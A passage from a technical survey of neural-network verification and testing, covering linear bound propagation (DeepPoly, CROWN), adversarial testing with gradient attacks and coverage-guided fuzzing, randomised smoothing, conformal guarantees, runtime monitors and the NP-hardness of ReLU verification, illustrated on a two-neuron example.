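$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The upper bound is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The ReLU's graph never goes above this line because it is flat and then rises. For the lower bound, both tools choose $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. When the areas are equal, DeepPoly takes $a = 0$. Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but a sum of $p$ neurons would have up to $2^p$ lower bounds, one for each combination.

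To find the largest value that a neuron can take, the algorithm works backwards from it:

1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output $h$ by a bound in terms of its own $z$, using the upper bound where the coefficient is positive and the lower bound where it is negative.
3. Replace each $z$ by its weighted sum of the layer before, and collect terms.
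4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs are left, then set each input to the end of its range that makes the expression largest.

On the two-neuron network, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper bound on each ReLU is $z/2 + 1$. Then

$$y = h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 + 2 \;=\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3 .$$

The running example of Singh and colleagues begins with the same two neurons. They obtain an upper bound of 4 on $y$ when they insert the intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$ directly, and 3 when they substitute back to the inputs. The second bound is tighter because collecting terms in step 3 cancels $x_2$. The lower bounds $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$ give $y \ge 0$, which is exact.

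The example continues for two more layers and ends in two scores, which lie in $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0, 2]$. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that the first score is always higher. But the formula for the first score includes the second, so if the algorithm treats the difference between them as another neuron, the second score cancels. The resulting bound shows that the difference is at least 1, which proves that the first score is always higher. Robustness checks bound a difference like this for each rival class.

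Step 4 also has a closed form. If each input may differ from $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$, the largest value of a linear expression $c \cdot x + d$ is

$$c \cdot x_0 + d + \epsilon \sum_i |c_i| .$$

For $x_1 + 2$ on the square, $x_0$ is the origin and $\epsilon = 1$, which again gives $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$ without using a solver at any stage.

Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons. Every unstable ReLU needs its own $l$ and $u$ before bounds can pass through it, so the algorithm has to run for every hidden neuron, layer by layer from the input. With $n$ neurons in each layer, one step back takes on the order of $n^2$ operations for a single neuron and $n^3$ for a whole layer. The $k$-th layer needs about $k$ such steps, or about $kn^3$ operations, so Zhang and colleagues put the total for $m$ layers at $O(m^2n^3)$. This is far more than the roughly $mn^2$ operations of an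 ordinary run of the network, but it is polynomial, whereas the worst-case running time of an exact method can double with every additional unstable neuron.

### Where the precision goes

None of these methods proves that $y$ is at most 2.5:

| Method | Range for $y$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 3 |
| Exact | 0 to 2 |

At the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both sums are 1, so both ReLUs output 1 and $y = 2$. The upper line, however, allows each output to be as high as 1.5, which gives the bound of 3. A linear solver given all three constraints on each ReLU ($h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h \le z/2 + 1$) would still return 3, because $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$ satisfies them all. Each of these constraints involves only one neuron. Adding the constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, which involves both, would lower the bound to 2.

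Constraints on several neurons at once can give better bounds than constraints on single neurons, but they take longer to compute. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them only for a few neurons that look likely to matter, chosen with heuristics that exact solvers use to decide where to split cases. With this method, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on handwritten digits and took 17% less time. Marabou also splits cases, so these figures measure the benefit of better bounds in a solver that combines the two techniques.

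Errors also compound as the network gets deeper. The gap between the upper line and the true ReLU is widest at $z = 0$, where it equals $-ul/(u-l)$. For a sum between −1 and 1 this is 0.5, and for a sum between −2 and 2 it is 1. If the limits on one layer are twice as wide as they should be, the next layer's error doubles, and that error widens the limits on the layer after it. Loose limits can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose a neuron's sum actually lies between 0.5 and 2. Its ReLU then returns the sum unchanged and needs no approximation. If the computed limits are −0.5 and 3, the analysis has to use the sloping line and may be off by as much as 0.43. A larger input region has a similar effect, since it widens the limits from the first layer on.

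### The founding experiments

AI2 could analyse networks that earlier sound tools could not, including convolutional ones, which slide small grids of weights across an image. The largest had 53,000 neurons. Gehr and colleagues used ten images of handwritten digits and ten small colour photographs. They set six limits on how much the bright pixels could brighten, which made 60 problems for each set of images. AI2 finished within a minute and a half on the convolutional digit network and within an hour on the convolutional photograph network.

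The choice of shape mattered a great deal. On a digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons, intervals proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. General polyhedra, which are more precise than either, took several days even on the smallest networks. The analysis proved fewer properties as the limit on brightening grew, partly because larger regions are more likely to contain real misclassifications. The share of properties proved therefore understates how often the analysis was right, by an unknown amount.

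Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the fully connected digit networks, with an hour for each problem. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same properties. On 1,200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. For these runs, AI2 kept up to 64 zonotopes instead of merging them at every ReLU. Reluplex did find counterexamples on the largest network, which AI2 cannot do. The comparison supports the claim that bounds scale better for proofs, but it gives no reason to discard exact methods when a property might be false.

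DeepPoly and DeepZ went further in size. Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of each type, discarded those that the network misclassified, and tried to prove local robustness for the rest. These are the results on the large convolutional networks, with the average time for each attempt:

| Images | Hidden units | Allowed change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
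| Digits | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| Digits | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
| Photographs | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50%, 39 s | 52%, 322 s |
| Photographs | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

An allowed change of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale from black to white, and 97% is an impressive figure for a network of 88,500 units. But that figure reflects the training as well as the analyser, because all the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which itself uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to prove robust. Ordinary training gives lower figures. On an ordinarily trained, fully connected digit network with 4,106 hidden units, DeepPoly proved 79% of the properties and DeepZ 58%, for an allowed change of only 0.01.

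DeepPoly was faster and more precise than DeepZ on fully connected networks. The difference was largest for smooth activation functions. On a tanh network with a perturbation of 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties and DeepZ proved 1%.

Singh and colleagues also proved robustness to rotation, apparently for the first time. They took one picture of a 3, let every pixel change by up to 0.001, and allowed any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. A single set of pixel limits covering all the rotations was far too loose, and the attempt failed within seconds. They then divided the range into 220 pieces of half a degree, computed tighter pixel limits for each, and ran DeepPoly on every piece, which completed the proof in about eight minutes.

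CROWN searches for the largest input change it can prove safe by repeatedly raising or lowering the limit $\epsilon$. On a photograph classifier with more than 10,000 neurons, this took about 50 seconds on one processor core. CROWN's provable limits were 19–26% larger on two large networks than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier tool that used parallel lines as bounds. Networks with tanh or arctan took only about 20% longer than ReLU networks.

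However, the changes that CROWN could prove harmless were tiny, averaging 0.00114 for the 10,000-neuron network. If brightness has a range of 1, as is usual, that is less than a third of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Each test also ruled out only one randomly chosen wrong class. The true safe distance may be much larger, but CROWN alone could not prove that changing every pixel by one step was harmless for a network of this kind.

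### What current tools handle

Bound propagation now covers most common designs. The library auto_LiRPA, which grew out of CROWN, runs on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues list convolutional and recurrent networks, networks with connections that skip layers, and transformers among the designs it supports, along with activation functions from ReLU and sigmoid to sines and cosines. (Transformers also need bounds for softmax and for products of two variables.)

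The original method fixes the slope $a$ of each neuron's lower bound at 0 or 1 by comparing areas. The library can instead adjust these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible. This cannot lower the limit of 3 on the two-neuron network, because both output weights are positive and the calculation therefore doesn't use the lower bounds. It can tighten the bound considerably in deeper networks with both positive and negative weights.

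PyRAT, which the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, offers intervals, several kinds of zonotope and its own version of DeepPoly. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the networks it can analyse include fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, and the functions include sigmoid, softmax and rounding down to a whole number. PyRAT came third in both the 2025 and the 2026 competitions. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on auto_LiRPA, won both. Both tools combine static analysis with other methods, so their rankings don't measure static analysis alone.

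PyRAT can also protect its proofs against its own rounding errors. In its sound mode, it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. According to Lemesle and colleagues, this mode runs only on CPUs, not on faster GPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

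## The case for running the network: tests, attacks and statistical guarantees

Testers do not have to guard against rounding errors in this way, because a test runs the program that engineers will deploy, on the same hardware if they like, so the result already includes any rounding errors. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) give this as part of their case for testing in *TensorFuzz*. Reluplex treats a network's matrix multiplications as perfectly linear, but they are not perfectly linear on a real computer, and training can exploit the difference. Odena and Goodfellow therefore wanted tests that work on "software as it actually exists".

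Running the network is also fast. The time it takes grows with the amount of arithmetic in the network and hardly depends on the activation function, because nobody has to work out bounds for a sigmoid or split a ReLU into cases. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that one prediction by VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes about 120 milliseconds on a single graphics card, including the gradient that guides the search. When a test fails, engineers have an actual input they can inspect, rerun and add to the training data.

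Passing every test proves nothing about untested inputs, so most of the ingenuity in this field goes into choosing which inputs to try.

### Random sampling

The two-neuron network will pass any number of random tests of the rule that $y$ is at most 2.5. Among a thousand points drawn uniformly from the square, the highest output is typically about 1.996. Such tests support the rule but cannot prove it.

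The rule "$y$ is at most 1.99" is false, but random sampling needs about 400 tries on average to find a counterexample. Nearly all the failures lie in the strip where $x_1$ is above 0.995, which is 0.005 wide and 2 tall. Two tiny triangles beside it bring the failing area to 0.010025 out of 4, or about 0.25% of the square.

A computer can make 400 tries almost instantly, but the odds get much worse with more inputs. If a failure requires 20 pixels all to be in the top tenth of their range, a random image triggers it once in $10^{20}$ tries. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) measured how much random search can miss on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The search was for pairs of similar images with a high ratio of output change to image change. Around one test image, a million random pairs gave a ratio of at most 3.23. A directed search,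 which tries small changes and keeps those that increase the ratio, reached 10.38.

### Following the gradient

Networks have a gradient almost everywhere, which ordinary programs lack. It gives the rate at which the output changes as each input value rises, and computing it costs only a few times as much as running the network. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, uses it as follows:

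1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss $L$ that rises as the network gets closer to breaking the specification. For a classifier, this could be a rival class's score minus the correct class's score.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step $\eta$, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the allowed region, put it back on the nearest edge. This is the projection.
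5. Run the network on the new input. Stop if it breaks the specification, and otherwise return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{m+1} = \Pi\big(x_m + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x_m))\big).$$

Written this way, the method increases the loss. It is called "descent" because this is equivalent to minimising the negative of the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of this kind.

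To attack the rule "$y$ is at most 1.99", the loss is simply $y$. Starting from $x_1 = 0.25$, $x_2 = 0.5$ with a step of 0.25, the attack runs like this:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Gradient of $y$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | (1, 1) | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (projected back from 1.25) | – | 2 |

Three steps achieved as much as 400 random tries. The starting point matters, though. If the attack starts at $x_1 = -0.5$, $x_2 = 0$, both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The same is true across a quarter of the square, which is why attackers restart from several random points.

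Verifiers use such attacks too, because a quick search can refute a rule that they might otherwise spend an hour trying to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a deliberately minimal competition entry called SuperSimple, which runs projected gradient descent first and computes bounds only if the attack fails.

### Recognising a wrong answer

It is easy to check whether a network has broken the rule "$y$ is at most 1.99", but much harder to decide which way a car should have steered in each of ten thousand generated road images. Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle. Testing local robustness requires no new oracle, on the assumption that a tiny change to the input leaves the right answer unchanged.

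Differential testing allows larger changes. It gives the same input to several systems built for the same job and looks for disagreement. If two driving networks steer left and another steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore, the tool of Pei and colleagues, searches for such disagreements by gradient ascent. It starts from an input that every network puts in the same class $c$, picks one network $j$ at random, and also picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. Then it changes the input step by step to increase

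$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$. Raising this total lowers network $j$'s probability for $c$ while keeping the other networks' probabilities high, and it also activates the neuron. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. After computing each gradient, DeepXplore removes the parts that would make the input unrealistic. For driving images, users can restrict it to brightening or darkening the whole picture, or to adding small black rectangles that look like dirt on the lens.

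Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on 15 networks, three each for handwritten digits, photographs, driving, malicious PDF files and malicious Android apps. It found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network from 2,000 starting inputs, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly output a left turn for a picture of a bend, but a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

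Differential testing needs at least two networks that differ enough to disagree on some inputs. When the training sets of two digit-recognition networks differed by only one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks share, as Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, and networks trained on the same data may well share mistakes.

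### Coverage as a guide

The neuron term in DeepXplore's formula is meant to vary the tests. Testers of ordinary software measure variety by the share of code lines their tests execute, but this is useless for networks, because almost every input runs the same multiplications. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed every line of code in their networks' programs but activated at most about a third of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold.

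They also tested the effect of the neuron term. In three comparisons on handwritten digits, including it moved the generated images 7–30% further from their starting images on average, but reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a few different mistakes are more useful than a thousand variants of one. The reasoning is sensible, but distance from the starting image is a crude measure of whether two mistakes differ in kind.

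Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz is a fuzzer that doesn't use gradients. It keeps a collection of inputs, changes them at random, and adds a changed input to the collection if it causes new behaviour. TensorFuzz records the values of some of the network's neurons and counts the behaviour as new if these values are further than a chosen distance from those of every earlier input in the collection. This works for any architecture, and it can look for failures that have no gradient to follow, such as the common numerical failure in which a calculation like zero divided by zero produces "not a number" (NaN).

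Odena and Goodfellow planted such a fault by training a digit classifier with a badly written loss function. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the standard dataset triggered the fault. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Because this fault was artificial, their second experiment is more persuasive. They cut a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16, as engineers often do to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but when TensorFuzz altered images to make the versions disagree, it succeeded for 70% of the images it started from. The changes could be large (up to 0.4 per pixel), so the result is better evidence of hidden differences between the versions than of everyday accuracy.

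Concolic testing uses a solver to find inputs that meet coverage goals existing tests have missed. DeepConcolic, a tool by Sun and colleagues, runs the network on an input and records which neurons are on. It then picks a neuron that no test has turned on, along with the test that came closest to doing so. It keeps each neuron in the earlier layers on or off, as it was in that test, and requires the chosen neuron to be on. The remaining constraints are then all linear, so a linear solver can find the nearest input that satisfies them.

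On the two-neuron network, the input $x_1 = 0.25$, $x_2 = 0.5$ turns neuron 1 on but leaves neuron 2 off, because neuron 2's sum is −0.25. Neuron 2 turns on when $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$. The next test is the nearest input that meets this condition, $x_1 = x_2 = 0.375$, with distance measured by the largest change to either coordinate. DeepConcolic solves one such linear problem for each new test and does not guarantee that its tests are exhaustive.

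DeepConcolic's tests activated 97.6% of the neurons in a digit-recognition network. DeepXplore's tests activated 81–83%, but it took only seconds, while DeepConcolic was much slower. In one setting, about 14% of DeepConcolic's digit tests were adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies), some of which changed no pixel by more than one step out of 255. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), a study that used DeepConcolic, says the testing increases confidence in the network's behaviour but does not guarantee it.

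### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does obtain a guarantee from running the network, but it has to change the classifier to get it. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem behind the usual version. Take any classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ makes many copies of the input $x$, adds random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. Formally,

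$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[f(x+\delta) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

which means that every pixel gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that $f$ returns class $a$ on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and $p$ is more than half. Then $g$ also returns $a$ for every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Distance here is L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left.

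The proof considers the worst case. When an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves the same distance with it. Class $a$ loses votes fastest when its region ends at a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. If a share $p$ of the cloud is on class $a$'s side of the boundary, the centre of the cloud is exactly $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from it, and class $a$ keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. The argument does not depend on layers, activation functions or the number of neurons, so it applies to a transformer as readily as to a small ReLU network.

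With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. It drops to 0.64 at $p = 0.9$ and to zero at $p = 0.5$.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so it must be estimated from a sample. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use typical settings: 100 noisy copies to choose the candidate class, 10,000 more to estimate its share, and a 0.1% risk of overestimating that share. If 9,900 of the 10,000 votes go to class $a$, the procedure uses a lower confidence limit of about 0.9865 instead of 0.99, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.11. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even a unanimous vote only shows that $p$ is at least about 0.9993, so 10,000 samples can never certify a radius above $3.2\sigma$. A hundred times as many samples would raise that maximum only to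 about $4.3\sigma$.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so an engineer who certifies $g$ and then deploys the original classifier $f$ has no guarantee for the deployed system. To benefit from the theorem, the system has to take a vote on every input, which multiplies the computation it needs, and it will sometimes abstain. The original classifier also has to recognise noisy pictures, which most classifiers do badly. A larger $\sigma$ allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

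Smoothing was the first certified method to give useful results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. In 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 74% at the same radius and 64% at a radius of 1. Their method cleans each noisy picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The cleaned pictures contain small errors that confuse the classifier, so Hedayatnia and colleagues search for especially confusing ones with a loop like projected gradient descent and train the classifier on them. Training on ordinary cleaned pictures gave 68% at a radius of 0.5. That comparison used 100 photographs, so the gain is only six photographs and could be sampling noise, but the improvement since 2019 is much too large for that.

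A radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet picture, it allows each to change by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale. CROWN's provable limits were about as small, but they were for a network of 10,000 neurons, while the diffusion model and classifier here have 639 million parameters in total.

Newer work tries to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network around each input, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On small colour photographs, it reports a certified accuracy of 81% at a radius of 3 (measured as the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 29% for the best earlier method in the comparison. This is a very large advance if the figures hold up. But the certificate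 is only as reliable as the approximation, a problem that sampling avoids by running the network itself.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal inference gives a weaker guarantee without changing the network. It bounds the output for most inputs drawn at random, rather than for every allowed input. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added it to NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, for networks too large to analyse exactly. The time this takes depends on how long the network takes to run, whatever its architecture.

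The basic method is to draw $m$ random inputs, run the network on each, score the results, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a chosen maximum error rate $\epsilon$, the bound is the score at position $\ell = \lceil (m+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. A new score from the same distribution will be at or below this bound with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

For the two-neuron network, the score can be $y$ itself. With $m = 999$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the position is 990, and the 990th smallest output will be around 1.96. The next random input therefore has at least a 99% probability of giving an output no higher than about 1.96.

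That 99% averages over all the samples one might have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives a worse bound. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore state the guarantee in two levels:

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr\big[R_{\text{new}} \le R_\ell\big] > 1-\epsilon\Big] \;>\; 1 - \mathrm{betacdf}_{1-\epsilon}(\ell,\, m+1-\ell).$$

Here $R_\ell$ is the bound, and betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, evaluated at $1-\epsilon$. The inner probability is over new inputs, and the outer one is over the random draw of the sample. In the example, using the output at position 990 as the bound gives an outer probability of only about 54%. Using the largest of the 999 outputs, around 1.996, raises that probability above 99.99%.

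For the two-neuron network, the false rule "$y$ is at most 1.99" holds on 99.75% of the square, so a conformal check at the 99% level will usually approve it. That approval is correct, because the check only requires the rule to hold for at least 99% of inputs. Yet projected gradient descent finds a violation in three steps. The conformal guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and an attacker has no reason to pick inputs that way. The distribution can also change without an attacker, for example when a network calibrated on pictures from one camera later receives pictures from another.

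The method is most useful where proofs are infeasible. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example to mark the lungs in an X-ray, so a verifier has to check thousands of outputs at once. Separate statistical guarantees for each pixel are hard to combine. If each of 10,000 pixels has a 0.1% chance of error, adding the chances gives a total above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Hashemi and colleagues instead bound all the pixels' scores together. They draw a convex shape around a cloud of sampled outputs, then use conformal inference to work out how far the shape must expand to contain new outputs. The distances by which outputs fall outside the shape are much smaller than the outputs, so the resulting bounds are tighter. The method then marks each pixel as robust, not robust or unknown. Tumlin and colleagues now offer this kind of analysis in NNV for lung X-rays, an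 application that exact verification cannot handle.

### Monitors in operation

A runtime monitor checks the network's outputs on the inputs it receives in use. It is usually a small ordinary program that tests each output against a rule and takes over if the output breaks it. For the two-neuron network, one line of code that replaces any $y$ above 2.5 with 2.5 would be enough. The combined system's output then obeys the rule whatever the network does, so nobody needs to prove anything about the network.

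Runtime monitoring only works for rules that the monitor can evaluate while the network runs. A monitor on the collision-avoidance system receives the same five numbers as the network, so it could check whether an intruder is straight ahead and closing and, if so, block the output "clear of conflict". Local robustness is harder to monitor, because a monitor that receives an altered photograph does not have the original to compare it with.

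*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) treats monitoring as testing that continues after deployment. It considers monitoring essential because test data rarely represent future data fully, and tests before release miss problems such as lost data or delayed calls. But detecting a failure is only useful if there is something safe to do next. For example, blocking "clear of conflict" still leaves a choice of four turns. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) notes that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with today's autopilots, but an unmanned aircraft may have no pilot ready to take over in time.

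## Whether non-linearity is what makes exact checking expensive

Of the three approaches, only exact checking has a running time that can double with each additional unstable neuron. The usual explanation, non-linearity, is partly right, but the term covers bends in a line, products of two unknowns and exponentials, which make checking hard in different ways.

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) listed three obstacles:

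- Networks typically have no branches, and symbolic execution works by exploring branches.
- Networks are highly non-linear, and solvers for the resulting constraints are not well developed.
- Modern networks have thousands of neurons, far more than symbolic tools can handle.

### Every ReLU as a branch

For ReLU networks, the missing branches are easy to supply. Gopinath and colleagues translate each neuron into code with an `if`, so each activation pattern becomes a path through the program. But there can be up to $2^n$ paths for $n$ unstable neurons.

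In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues tested a network with 19 ReLUs, which has $2^{19}$ = 524,288 conceivable paths. They found it infeasible to list all the paths before checking which were possible. Many paths are impossible. For example, two neurons with no bias that receive the same single input, with weights $w$ and $-w$, cannot both be on. Böing and colleagues therefore build paths one layer at a time and drop a partial path as soon as the solver finds that no input can follow it.

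On a network with 38 ReLUs, finding the possible paths took 15 hours, and checking a property on them took another five and a half minutes. The solver MathSAT checked the same property in 43 minutes when given the whole network at once. The list of paths can be reused, but finding it first would save time only after about 24 properties of similar difficulty. Another solver, Z3, needed more than five days for the whole-network problem. With the same network and non-linearity, the choice of solver changed the time by a factor of more than 160.

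A network's branches are also more closely linked than those of most programs. In a fully connected network, the first layer's tests generally depend on every input, so a small change to one input can flip many of them at once. In the two-neuron network, moving $x_1$ from 0.01 to −0.01 with $x_2$ at zero turns both neurons off.

DeepCheck, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, avoids the explosion in the number of paths by following only one. It runs the network on a picture, records the path, and checks whether changing one pixel could change the answer without leaving that path. In a picture of a 3, it found the only such pixel, and turning that pixel black changes the network's answer to 8. DeepCheck can also rank pixels by their coefficients in the path's linear formula. The vulnerable pixel ranked 21st, while a scan from the top left corner would have reached it on the 346th attempt. The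 method cannot find attacks that switch to another path, so a failed search does not prove robustness.

Checking even one path can be difficult, although no non-linearity remains once the path is fixed. If only one pixel is unknown, the problem is a list of linear inequalities in one variable. Gopinath and colleagues report that this can still strain modern SMT solvers, because the expressions are so long that parsing and simplifying them takes considerable effort.

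### A ladder of difficulty

Complexity theory asks how the time needed to solve a problem must grow as the problem gets larger. The problem here is to decide whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output, when linear inequalities describe both sets. Its difficulty depends on the activation function:

| Activation functions | Difficulty of the exact question | What this means |
|---|---|---|
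| None (weighted sums only) | In P | A linear solver answers in polynomial time |
| ReLU | NP-complete | A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one may take exponential time |
| Squares, cubes and other non-linear polynomials | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | As hard as solving any system of polynomial equations and inequalities |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic ReLU together | Equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem | Whether any algorithm always gives an answer depends on a question open since the 1950s |

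A network without activation functions is called affine. Removing the two ReLUs from the two-neuron network makes its output $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2) = 2x_1$, whose largest value is 2. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that checking an affine network is a special case of linear programming, which is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The time needed to check an affine network therefore grows at most polynomially with its size.

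### How a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. No such method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

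For ReLU networks, a "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample itself as evidence. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in that argument. Because the inputs are real numbers, every counterexample might need an enormous number of digits, and no one had ruled this out. They instead use the activation pattern as evidence, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear solver can check whether a matching counterexample exists. Their proof also implies that if any counterexample exists, a reasonably short one does too.

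To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, it is enough to turn a known hard problem into a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three parts each, such as

$$(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or } B \text{ or not } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } B \text{ or } C \text{ or } D).$$

The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If $a$ is the input for $A$, then $1-a$ stands for "not $A$". The network also needs two kinds of penalty.

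One penalty forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1:

$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1).$$

Up to $x = \tfrac12$ this equals $x$, and from there on it equals $1-x$. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is therefore zero only at the two ends. (Sälzer and Lange use the negative of this expression.) The other penalty flags a false clause:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{the sum of the clause's three parts}).$$

If all three parts are 0, the penalty is 1. If at least one of them is 1, the penalty is 0. The network's output is the sum of all the penalties, which is never negative:

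| $a, b, c, d$ | Penalty for fractions | Penalty for false clauses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 (second clause) | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The output is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle, so a verifier that can check the rule "the output is always positive" can solve any 3-SAT problem. The last row shows why the problem is hard. If fractions carried no penalty, the puzzle would be trivial, because setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause of every formula. The bend in the first penalty rules this out by forcing each variable to be 0 or 1.

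Katz and colleagues had used a different penalty for this purpose, but Sälzer and Lange show that it failed because it allowed every input between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds.

The problem is hard even for very simple networks. The network above has a single hidden layer, with two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses would need 600 ReLUs, twice as many as one of the aircraft networks has. Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, which are zero, one positive number and one negative number. According to *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023), the problem is NP-complete for every piecewise linear activation function with rational coefficients, unless the function is a straight line.

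### Products and exponentials

Squaring makes the problem harder because it allows a network to multiply. If the ReLUs in the two-neuron network are replaced with squares and the second output weight is changed to −1, the output becomes

$$(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2 = 4x_1x_2.$$

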